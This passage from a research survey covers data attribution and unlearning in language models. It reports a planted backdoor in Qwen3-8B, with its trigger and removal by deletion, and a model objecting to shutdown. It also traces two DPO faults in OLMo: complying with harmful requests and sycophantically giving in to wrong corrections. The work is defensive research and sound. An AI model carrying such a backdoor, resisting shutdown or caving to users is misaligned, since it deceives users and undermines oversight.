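Researchers can bring the estimate closer to retraining by tracing a text's effect through the training run. Each training step changes the parameters slightly, and those changes affect every later step. A method called unrolling traces these effects backward from the final model. An exact calculation requires the model's state at every step, and Bae and colleagues knew of no one who had done it for a model with more than 300,000 parameters.

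The SOURCE method divides training into a few segments and assumes that the gradients and curvature stay roughly constant within each one. Most experiments in the SOURCE paper used six saved checkpoints in three segments. The method takes several times as much computation as an influence function with EK-FAC, but it can estimate the effect of removing a text from one particular stage of training.

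The usual way to measure agreement with retraining is the linear datamodeling score, which *TRAK* (2023) defines. Researchers train models on many random subsets of the data and measure each model's behavior. They then predict each result by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that subset. The linear datamodeling score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the subsets. A score of 1 means the method ranks the subsets correctly, and 0 means its predictions are no better than chance.

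Bae and colleagues ran this test with 100 subsets per task, retraining on each subset at least five times. SOURCE scored higher than EK-FAC influence functions and the other methods on nearly every task, and its advantage was clear for models trained in two stages or stopped early. In a separate test, they deleted the training examples that each method ranked highest for a correct prediction and retrained. The deletions chosen by SOURCE turned more correct predictions into errors than those chosen by the other methods. The largest model in these experiments was a GPT-2 with 120 million parameters. All the methods did much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example, which is so small that it is hard to measure even by retraining.

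*MAGIC*, by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, avoids the approximation in SOURCE. It fixes the initial parameters and data order, then computes the exact influence by working backward through the recorded training run, storing only a few states at a time and recomputing the rest. When the researchers removed a random 1% of an image classifier's training data, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, which they fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing.

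These are the strongest results for any estimate of a deletion, but they cover a narrow case. The language models were already pretrained, so the deletions affected only the fine-tuning data. The researchers predicted the loss on test questions, and their accuracy fell as more data was removed, up to 20%. As in the toy example, even an exact influence is only the slope at the starting point, and the true effect curves away from it.

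MAGIC also needs a training process that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard setups don't. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also finds that whether such attributions are valid depends on the training recipe. Running a few hundred ordinary steps first can make training smooth enough, but then MAGIC cannot attribute anything to the data used in those steps. Attributing each behavior takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the approach to many test questions at once.

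### When a simpler search works as well

An attribution method can be useful without accurately predicting the results of retraining, as long as it finds the right documents. *DATE-LM* tests how well methods do this on practical tasks. In one task, each method has to rank fewer than 100 unsafe examples above the 10,000 ordinary conversations they are hidden among.

No method was best at every task in the benchmark. On some tasks, a simple alternative, such as a language model trained to classify text, matched or beat attribution. Attribution also got much worse at finding unsafe examples when the ordinary data included similar prompts with safe responses, such as refusals. Developers often train on such refusals, and deleting them by mistake could make a model less safe.

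A classifier has an advantage here because unsafe text is recognizable. It can find text that resembles a known problem, but it cannot detect harmless-looking text that causes the behavior. To find such text, researchers need to estimate each text's effect on the model.

### Estimates that answer different questions

Two accurate attribution methods can disagree because they may estimate different things, as Li and colleagues found with their image classifier. In their account, an influence has no definite value until researchers specify the behavior they measure, the change they make to the data, and the training process that follows.

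The classifier sorted small pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. For each of 1,000 test pictures, the researchers ranked 1,000 training pictures by influence, then changed one part of the specification and ranked them again. The table gives the agreement between each pair of rankings as Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| What changed | The two versions compared | Agreement |
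|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Loss, or raw score for the correct answer | 0.41 |
| Behavior | Loss, or lead over the best wrong answer | 0.75 |
| Change to the data | Removal, or a tiny extra weight | 0.98 |
| Change to the data | Removal, or a large extra weight | 0.77 |
| Training process | One more training step, or five | 0.96 |
| Training process | One more training step, or a linear estimate of full re-optimization | 0.04 |

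An agreement of 0.41 means that the two rankings put about 70% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The last row matters most for comparing methods. Some methods that need little compute effectively estimate the effect of one more training step on an example, whereas an influence function estimates where the parameters would settle after full re-optimization. The resulting rankings can be almost unrelated even when both estimates are accurate.

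Researchers who retrain a model can count its deceptive answers. Estimates made without retraining need a gradient, which a count doesn't have, so researchers have to substitute a smoother measure. To see how much the choice of measure matters, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model, on science questions. Some training examples had wrong answers, and others had explanations copied from other questions, on the same topic where possible. Measuring the score of the answer token worked well for finding the wrong answers, while measuring the loss on the explanation found them barely better than chance. The loss on the explanation worked better for finding the mismatched explanations.

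### Removing a planted backdoor

Li and colleagues also planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a trigger appears. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions. They poisoned 500 of these with a note about a "calibration protocol", a "Review Set" label and a wrong answer. Another 500 had the same note but a "Practice Set" label and a correct answer. After training, the model gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of new questions with both the note and the "Review Set" label.

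The researchers then ranked the training data with several methods, removed the top 500 examples from each ranking, and retrained. TracIn was the most successful method. It multiplies the gradients of the behavior and the training example at several checkpoints and adds up the products, without using the curvature matrix. The experiment's results are averages over three seeds.

| Examples removed | Share of poisoned examples removed | Planted answers after retraining |
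|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 10.5% | 80.9% |
| Top 500 by TRAK, using the answer score | 19.5% | 81.1% |
| Top 500 by TracIn, using the loss on the whole response | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| Top 500 by TracIn, using the answer score | 84.3% | 5.3% |
| All 500 poisoned examples | 100% | 5.0% |

With the right measure of behavior, TracIn did almost as well as deleting every poisoned example. The remaining 5% is about what ordinary mistakes would produce, since the model also got about 5% of normal questions wrong. Deleting 500 random examples had no effect, so the result is not due to having less training data. When TracIn used the loss on the whole response, the results varied widely between seeds. That loss is averaged over every token, and most of the tokens belong to the explanation, while the backdoor changes only the answer.

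About 80 poisoned examples remained after the successful deletion, but they were too few to sustain the backdoor. Nearly all of the harmless examples with the same note also remained, and they may have helped by teaching the model to answer correctly despite the note.

TracIn worked well on Qwen3-8B but was much worse at ranking the poisoned examples on Llama 3.1 8B, which learned the backdoor less reliably. Comparing the model's internal activity on different texts worked better than TracIn on Llama, but the same technique had picked out many of the harmless examples on Qwen3-8B.

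### When an estimate counts as evidence

Li and colleagues knew which examples were poisoned, so they could see which rankings were wrong. For a natural behavior, nobody knows in advance which examples caused it, so a wrong ranking can look as convincing as a correct one.

An estimate is evidence about where a behavior came from if the same method has already predicted the results of retraining in a comparable case, meaning one with a similar model, stage of training and measure of behavior, and deletions of a similar kind and size. MAGIC meets this standard for random deletions of 1% of a fine-tuning set. Its linear estimate is less reliable for deleting the 1% that it ranks highest, because those examples all push the behavior the same way and the total change is larger. In a random sample, examples that support the behavior and examples that oppose it partly cancel out. Researchers could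 check the method by retraining after a few deletions for which it predicts large effects and a few for which it predicts none. If the results match, its predictions for similar deletions deserve more trust.

Without such a check, an estimate is only a lead. The Hal scene is a good lead because it suggests a specific experiment. Researchers could delete stories about machines and people struggling to survive, retrain the model, and see whether it still objects to being shut down. They would need to compare the result with that of deleting the same number of other stories. Nobody did this for the 52-billion-parameter model, so the study shows which texts the formula ranks highest for the objection, but not whether those texts cause it.

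If deleting the top-ranked texts changes nothing, the ranking may be wrong. Someone who had used only TRAK on the backdoor would have deleted 500 examples, seen no change, and perhaps concluded that the cause was spread across many texts, when a different set of 500 examples caused nearly all of the behavior. The finding that the shutdown response has a diffuse cause could also be wrong, because it rests on the same untested scores as the ranking.

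## Unlearning and removable modules as substitutes for deletion

Unlearning alters the finished model, and researchers can then count the altered model's deceptive answers just as they would after retraining. This takes far less compute than retraining. An influence function, by contrast, predicts how a deletion would change a behavior but does not produce a model that researchers can test.

### How unlearning works

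Ordinary training lowers the loss on every text. Gradient ascent, the simplest form of unlearning, raises it on a forget set, the texts whose influence researchers want to remove. On its own, this soon damages the model's other abilities, so many methods also use a retain set, a sample of text that the model should still handle well. Training then minimizes:

loss on the retain set − loss on the forget set

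*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with two others. Maximizing entropy (MaxEnt) trains the model to give every possible next token equal probability on the forget set. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activity in certain layers toward a random direction on the forget set, while keeping it close to the original on the retain set.

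None of these objectives refers to the model that retraining would produce. A model never trained on Korean would predict Korean text badly, but gradient ascent can make the predictions even worse, because the formula doesn't include a stopping point and researchers have to choose one.

### Finding sources by unlearning

There are two ways to use unlearning for attribution. Researchers can unlearn a source and measure the behavior, or unlearn an example of the behavior and see which training texts the model then predicts worse. For one small step, the two are equivalent. If a step of size η raises the loss on text A, the loss on text B changes by about:

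η × (gradient of the loss on A · gradient of the loss on B)

Swapping the source and the behavior gives the same number, so a single run that unlearns the behavior can replace a separate run for each source. However, the two approaches' results differ more as the number of steps grows.

In *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, Isonuma and Titov (2024) tested two methods: UnTrac, which unlearns a training source by gradient ascent, and UnTrac-Inv, which unlearns the test text. They trained a 125-million-parameter language model on eight sources, including Wikipedia, books and news. They then retrained it for the same number of steps, leaving out one source at a time, and measured how the loss changed on toxic statements, gender-biased sentences and false answers to questions. The table gives the correlation between each method's estimates and these changes in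 loss when all eight sources were the same size.

| Method | Toxic statements | Biased sentences | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnTrac | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| UnTrac-Inv | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Influence function (Arnoldi version) | −0.07 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| TracIn | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.59 |

Unlearning did best overall, but a correlation of 0.42 leaves most of the variation unexplained. The researchers also chose their settings using the toxic statements, for which they already had the retraining results. The choice matters a lot, since plain gradient ascent, without the adaptive step sizes they chose, gave UnTrac a correlation of −0.15. Someone investigating a new behavior would have no retraining results to check their settings against.

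Unlearning a source could also break something superficial, such as the habit of answering with a number, and make the source look more important than it is. To check for this, Isonuma and Titov fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on small artificial datasets. Some shared a task with the test questions, and others shared only the answer format. UnTrac attributed more influence to the datasets with the same task, as retraining did.

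The most direct check of unlearning an output against retraining comes from image generation. In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) took 110 model-generated images. For each one, they raised the model's loss on that image while penalizing changes to parameters that mattered for the training data. They then ranked all 118,287 training images by how much worse the model fit them, removed the top images and retrained from scratch.

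Removing 500 images at random raised the loss on the generated image by 0.0035, and removing the 500 that Wang and colleagues' method ranked highest raised it by 0.0056. With 4,000 images, the increases were 0.0035 and 0.0098. D-TRAK, a gradient-based method, did almost as well on this measure, and deleting its top images changed the regenerated pictures more. Without the penalty, Wang and colleagues' method did no better than random deletion.

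A method that ranks single images well can still give poor estimates for whole groups. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) made image models unlearn entire groups of training images, then checked whether each method and retraining identified the same group as most important for a generated image. With ten object classes, their method agreed with retraining for 73% of images, compared with 66% for visual similarity. With 16 artistic styles, agreement was 46%, compared with 34% for similarity and 5%, about the level of guessing, for Wang and colleagues' method. For the styles, retraining meant fine-tuning the same pretrained model without each style, rather than training from scratch. Even on the easier object task, a different unlearning formula cut agreement from 73% to 62%.

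### How an unlearned model differs from a retrained one

The order in which a model learned its data affects what happens when it unlearns some of it. In a toy model with one parameter θ, suppose that the forget set has taught it to match a number y, with loss (θ − y)². Each step of gradient ascent moves it away from y:

new θ = θ + 2η(θ − y)

Suppose two models learned the same data in different orders and ended with slightly different values of θ. Each unlearning step multiplies the gap by 1 + 2η. With η = 0.05, the gap grows by 10% per step and is almost seven times as large after 20 steps. If retraining would give a single value of θ, the two models cannot both stay close to it. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for linear models with many parameters.

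They also fine-tuned language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets, changing only the position of a safety dataset that taught refusals. The other three datasets stayed in the same order, so retraining without the safety dataset would be the same in all four cases. But unlearning gave very different results. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 14.9 when the safety dataset had come first and by only 2.9 when it had come last. The effect on mathematics scores also varied by more than 20 percentage points with the order.

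The proof and experiments cover methods that use gradients only from the forget set, including UnTrac, but not methods that also use a retain set. Isonuma and Titov's pretraining test mixed all eight sources in a single stage, so UnTrac's agreement with retraining may not carry over to an assistant trained in several stages.

Brief fine-tuning shows whether unlearning removed knowledge or only hid it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others that no one could guess from the first set. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy. Since the fine-tuning data did not contain the answers, the knowledge must still have been in the parameters. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) restored almost all of the original performance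 by training on unrelated data. They also found that rephrasing the questions, or putting five worked examples in the prompt, could raise accuracy more than tenfold.

Unlearning that changes the model's answers more thoroughly would not necessarily fix this. Lee and colleagues trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two models' predictions were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. A randomly initialized model trained to copy the same predictions learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

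An unlearned model could therefore be a fair substitute for testing present behavior but a poor one for testing the effects of later training. This matters for finding the source of an assistant's behavior, because post-training may bring back what unlearning has hidden. Training a new model on the unlearned model's outputs makes the removal more durable, but uses much of the compute that unlearning would have saved.

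O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with models treated after training by circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it relates to dangerous biology. Before any tampering, the two approaches worked about equally well. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did on the cloze version. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but not filtering.

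Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models also made them do badly on biology questions even when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Deletion leaves the ability to use such an abstract intact. A model treated with circuit breaking therefore keeps hidden knowledge that a retrained model would lack, and it fails at reading tasks that a retrained model could do.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

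Developers can avoid some of these problems by preparing during training for a later deletion. In 2024, Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing, which directs what a model learns from chosen data into a reserved set of parameters. After training, developers set those parameters to zero.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes an improved version called selective gradient masking. Text labeled with the unwanted topic updates only the reserved parameters. On some of the other text, the method switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. The remaining text updates all the parameters as usual. The original version blocked some error signals as they passed back through the network, which also disturbed learning in other parameters. The new version calculates all the gradients normally and then discards the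 unwanted updates.

The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. They compared it with a model trained without biology articles, another trained without biology or related subjects such as medicine, and one that unlearned biology with RMU. They then fine-tuned each model on text that was half biology until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia.

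| How the researchers removed biology | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Masking was as durable as filtering. It also removed more biology knowledge than either filter at the same level of general performance, although general learning was about 5% less efficient.

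Training with reserved parameters can also compensate for missing labels. In a test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without a label. After they zeroed the reserved parameters, the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on about 1 million tokens of Spanish. Once the reserved parameters specialize in Spanish, unlabeled Spanish text mostly updates them too. This could help when a behavior comes from many documents, since a search for them always misses some. But it also makes the deletion less definite, because zeroing the parameters removes whatever they absorbed, rather than the effect of a known list of documents.

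Gradient masking does not always work this well. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used it to keep what a model learned from repeated sequences in reserved neurons, apart from what it learned from the rest of the data. The model performed worse than an ordinary one even with those neurons in place, and removing them did more damage to its general predictions as training went on.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to several categories at once. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a module gave results close to those of filtering its category out of the training data, and the results were similarly close in a simpler experiment on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When half of the data had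 no labels, the model without the relevant modules predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model would after 60% of its training. A model trained on filtered data predicted it as well as an ordinary model would after 85%, because the unlabeled documents stayed in the data.

One training run with four modules gives 16 combinations of modules switched on or off. Researchers could switch off two modules at once to find redundant causes, such as forum posts and novels that each teach a model to make threats.

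The separation is incomplete, however. In the 800-million-parameter model, text from a removable category also updated the shared parameters about half the time. Roland and colleagues measured only the loss on text, and they do not know whether post-training would preserve the separation. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to behavior in post-training, using reinforcement learning to train removable adapters on a frozen pretrained model with up to 8 billion parameters.

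### Training a separate module on each dataset

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) kept the datasets completely separate. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on public web text. For each of seven other datasets, including news, code and Reddit posts, they copied part of this model and trained the copy on that dataset alone, keeping the public model frozen. The final model combines the copies, called experts, and uses a router to choose which experts process each token.

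Removing an expert removes everything the model learned from that expert's dataset, because neither the public model nor any other expert was trained on it. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. However, a classifier had separated the news from the public web text, so the public model was trained on any articles the classifier missed. Removing the news expert doesn't remove what the model learned from those articles.

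The result is also the counterfactual for an unusual kind of model, because FlexOlmo's experts never train together. An ordinary model learns from all its data together, and a behavior may depend on how two sources interact during training. Removing a FlexOlmo expert cannot reveal such an effect. In a version with four datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 on a set of standard tests, while a model trained jointly on the same data with twice the compute averaged 51.5. A joint model trained with the same compute as FlexOlmo and half the data averaged 46.3.

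All these designs require developers to choose the categories before training. If an assistant unexpectedly starts threatening users, developers can test the effect of novels this way only if novels already have their own module. Otherwise they must retrain without novels, estimate the effect or use unlearning. Even with that module, imitating the deletion of novels from pretraining would require developers to switch it off in the pretrained model and repeat post-training from there, because the original assistant may have learned from responses that the module helped to shape.

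## Two faults traced to preference data

Deletion experiments are more practical in post-training than in pretraining because the datasets are much smaller. Researchers can find a fault in a released model, delete the examples they suspect, and repeat only the training stage that introduced the fault. Two faults in the OLMo family arose during DPO. OLMo 2 7B began to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, and OLMo 3 7B became more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Researchers used nearly the same method to look for the responsible data in both cases. Deleting the examples they found removed most of the first fault but almost none of the second.

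For each pair of responses, DPO tries to raise this margin:

margin = rise in log-probability of the chosen response − rise in log-probability of the rejected response

Both rises are relative to the model before DPO. Features shared by the two responses largely cancel out, so the model learns from their differences, including ones the developers never meant to reward.

### Harmful requests with a formatting instruction

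Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied the OLMo 2 fault in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), a paper from the interpretability research company Goodfire. In one test, they asked the model 100 times to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. It refused every time, both before and after DPO. When they added "(no more than 50 words)" to the request, the model still always refused before DPO but complied 95% of the time after it. The larger OLMo 2 32B had a worse version of the same fault.

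The preference data consisted of 378,000 pairs written by 20 language models. Several models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The best answer became the chosen response, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected response.

To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri first collected clear examples of the fault. They had a language model write 8,000 harmful requests and added formatting instructions to them. They kept the 150 prompts that got a harmful response only from the model after DPO, and only with the formatting instruction. They then ran the responses from before and after DPO through the earlier model, the SFT checkpoint, and averaged its internal activity over each response. Subtracting one average from the other gave a direction for the fault:

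behavior vector = average over the 150 prompts of (activity on the DPO model's response − activity on the SFT model's response)

They described each training pair in the same way:

datapoint vector = activity on the chosen response − activity on the rejected response

The score of a pair is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A high score means the chosen response differs from the rejected one in roughly the way the faulty response differs from a refusal.

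As a check, the researchers steered the SFT model with the behavior vector. The model then complied more often with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but hardly more often with those that did not. The vector had therefore captured the specific fault, not a general willingness to do harm.

The highest score was 0.59. High-scoring pairs typically had a harmful or explicit prompt, often with detailed instructions on tone and format. The chosen response usually complied and the rejected one refused. One prompt asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. In the lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen response refused and the rejected one complied.

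### Deleting pairs, reversing labels and dropping models

A similarity score does not predict how much a deletion will change the model, so Xiao and Aranguri tested their ranking by retraining. They changed the data, repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint, and measured harmful responses on 120 prompts from real chatbot conversations.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses |
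|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Delete every pair with a response from any of four models | 84% |

The first deletion removed only 8% of the pairs and did not noticeably affect the model's mathematics or instruction-following, though the model refused slightly more harmless requests. The researchers compared their ranking with random deletion and with two alternatives that each cost about ten times as much to run. In one, a language model judged how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. The other, called LESS, compared gradients. The researchers' ranking did best when they deleted 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives beat it at the smallest deletion. It was good at finding a large set of pairs that together caused much of the fault, but not at putting the most harmful ones at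 the very top.

An alternative to deleting a preference pair is to swap its labels. If a pair pushes the model slightly toward compliance, deleting it removes that push, while swapping its labels replaces it with an equal push toward refusal, so the change is roughly twice as large. But teaching a model to refuse would make it comply less often even if it had learned to comply from other data. The 63% from deletion is therefore better evidence of where the fault came from, although swapping the labels was the stronger repair. Swapping also slightly lowered the model's mathematics score.

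To choose which models to drop, the researchers counted how often each model's chosen responses appeared among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They tried four rankings, and each produced a different set of four models. The best set came from a variant of their method that compared every pair with each of the 150 examples of the fault and kept the highest similarity. The 84% reduction is hard to compare with the 63%, because dropping four models probably removed far more data. If all 20 models had appeared equally often, dropping four would have removed about 37% of the pairs.

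Xiao and Aranguri clustered a sample of the preference pairs and found that some rewarded complying with harmful requests and others rewarded refusing them. The fault came from the balance between the two kinds of pairs, which the deletion shifted toward refusal.

The preference data for OLMo 3, called Dolci, had a similar problem. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) compared the activity of SAE features on its chosen and rejected responses. The differences predicted how a model's own responses would change during DPO with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. Some pairs rewarded compliance with harmful requests, and models trained on the data complied more often. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) describes pairs that disguise such requests as fiction, including one in which a rogue AI has to find a dealer in a world without ethics. Ai2 (2026),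 which developed OLMo, says that releasing individual pairs and intermediate checkpoints made this kind of tracing possible.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared filtering with reward shaping, which keeps the data but subtracts a penalty from the training reward when a response shows an unwanted concept. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without raising refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can only remove the data's effect on the model, but a strong enough penalty, like a swapped label, can reverse it.

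Another of their tests shows that deleting data from one training stage can miss a cause in another. They removed DPO pairs that rewarded an odd and unwelcome genre of fan fiction, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write it. The SFT data contained a much larger set of such stories, so DPO may have amplified a habit the model already had.

### Giving in to a wrong correction

The OLMo 3 fault is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to please the user rather than tell the truth. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured it with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After each answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which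 the model switched to a wrong answer.

The rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, and it stayed about the same through reinforcement learning. It depends heavily on how the user objects. In a separate test where the user also named a specific wrong answer, the model gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterward, so that test showed no fault caused by DPO. Bhalla and colleagues also found that DPO on Dolci barely changed the results of several standard sycophancy tests, on which the SFT model already scored high. They found one narrow exception, a tendency to praise users who asked profound-sounding but nonsensical questions about physics.

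Blank and colleagues looked for training examples that openly showed a model giving in to a user. Only 4% of Dolci's 260,000 pairs were conversations with more than one turn, and only 11 of those had a user correcting a fact. None of the 11 showed the fault. The researchers then used a language model to classify whether each response agreed with an opinion or belief the user had expressed. About 6% of both the chosen and the rejected responses did. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time, so on the surface the data discouraged sycophancy.

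The researchers then ranked the pairs by Xiao and Aranguri's method, deleted up to 60,000 of them, and repeated DPO. Sycophancy hardly fell, even though the largest deletion removed 23% of the data, compared with 8% in the OLMo 2 experiment.

This failure alone does not show that the cause was diffuse, because the ranking may have missed the right pairs. Blank and colleagues also changed the method slightly by recording each response's activity in the model that wrote it, so their behavior vector mixed differences between the responses with differences between the two models. The test answers were also single letters, which may make them a poor guide to what matters in a long training response.

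A different search failed too. Logit-linear selection, which Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues introduced in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), finds pairs that a given instruction would make a model favor. Let s be an instruction, such as one telling the model to yield to social pressure. The score of a pair is:

log-probability gap between chosen and rejected with s − the same gap without s

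Blank and colleagues trained models on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs from one part of Dolci. With OLMo 3's own training settings, these models were no more sycophantic than models trained on 25,000 random pairs, and with other settings the difference was under 3 percentage points. Deleting the selected pairs did not reduce sycophancy. The same technique did produce a more sycophantic model from an older preference dataset, so it can work when the data contains pairs that encourage sycophancy.

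### The difference between two teachers

Half of Dolci came from a recipe called delta learning, which pairs a strong teacher's response with a weak teacher's and treats the strong teacher's as better. For all 125,000 of these pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters, wrote the rejected one. For most of the rest, the responses came from a pool of 23 models and GPT-4.1 judged them. When Blank and colleagues trained on the delta learning pairs alone, the sycophancy rate rose above that of the original DPO model. Training on the judged pairs alone raised the rate to only 21%.

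In the same test, Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. To find out whether this difference was responsible, the researchers kept the prompts, had other pairs of teachers write the responses, and trained 15 new models. They compared each model's sycophancy with:

ln(sycophancy rate of the chosen teacher ÷ sycophancy rate of the rejected teacher)

They chose this measure because of how DPO works. When one teacher writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of the first teacher's probability of writing a given response divided by the second's. The ratio of the sycophancy rates is a rough stand-in for that. It explained about three quarters of the variation between students (R² = 0.76).

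The full results include some awkward cases. The last two columns of this table give the formula's value and the student's sycophancy rate, which was 12.5% before DPO.

| Chosen teacher | Rejected teacher | Log-ratio | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
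| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 0.2 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

Larger models are often more sycophantic, so the student might be learning something else that distinguishes a large teacher from a small one. Qwen3-14B was slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, yet students became much more sycophantic when Qwen3-14B wrote the chosen responses, which supports this suspicion. The two OLMo-2 models are evidence against it, because the smaller model was more sycophantic and students became more sycophantic when it wrote the chosen responses. The teachers' sycophancy is a good predictor overall, but it is probably not the only difference that matters.

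The students could also become far more sycophantic than either of their teachers. With Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B as teachers, the student's sycophancy rate reached 38.1%, nearly three times that of the more sycophantic teacher. DPO pushes the model along the difference between the two teachers without limiting it to the chosen teacher's level. SFT on Dolci's chosen responses raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did. Six other training methods that contrast good and bad responses raised it at least as much as DPO.

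The last row of the table shows the result of reversing the labels. The rate fell from 35% to 0.6% according to the paper's main text, though an appendix lists the starting rate as 38.1%. Reversal took the model well below its rate before DPO, even though deleting groups of pairs had never made much difference. The signal responsible was therefore in the labels, but it was spread across the dataset.

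Reversal would be a bad fix here because it trains the model to prefer the weak teacher's answers. After reversal, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 57.7% to 39.3%, partly because it often ran out of space before giving an answer. It still gave in 82% of the time when the user named a specific wrong answer. Blank and colleagues suggest instead choosing teachers with similar sycophancy rates or drawing responses from a large pool of models.

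### Why one cause was concentrated and the other diffuse

In the OLMo 2 data, the relevant pairs visibly contrasted complying with refusing. Most prompts are harmless and offer no such contrast, so the model learned the behavior from a limited part of the dataset, and each of those pairs had a strong effect. In the delta learning data for OLMo 3, the same two models wrote every pair, so any small but consistent difference between them could recur in answers about cooking, code or history, even if neither response looked sycophantic.

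An example with invented numbers shows why the same ranking can find one cause and miss the other. Suppose pairs are ranked by an estimate of how far each pushes the model toward a fault, and the estimates are typically off by 100 units. If 3,000 out of 125,000 pairs push by 500 units each and the rest not at all, nearly all of the 3,000 will rank near the top, and deleting them will end the fault. If all 125,000 pairs push by 12 units each, the total is the same, but the ranking is random. Deleting the top 60,000 would then remove just under half of the push, as would deleting any other 60,000.

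Losing half of the push may also matter less than it sounds. Blank and colleagues trained models on random samples of the delta learning pairs:

| Pairs used for DPO | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

A model trained on 75,000 pairs was already about as sycophantic as one trained on all of Dolci. Blank and colleagues conclude that developers could remove over 70% of the dataset without affecting sycophancy. This holds only if the remaining pairs come from the delta learning half, which had the stronger effect.

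These samples show how redundant the data is, but they can't distinguish a diffuse cause from a concentrated one. If a few thousand special pairs were responsible, a random 60% of the data would still contain about 60% of them. The evidence for a diffuse cause is the two failed searches, the absence of open examples, and the large effect of changing the teachers while keeping the prompts. A stricter test would train separate models on pairs about different subjects. If pairs about code, history and cooking each made the model more sycophantic, the signal could not be confined to a few special prompts.

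Deleting 30,000 pairs left more than a third of the OLMo 2 fault in place, so that fault was not perfectly concentrated either. The two cases differ in degree, but by enough to determine whether deleting individual pairs worked.

### Subliminal learning

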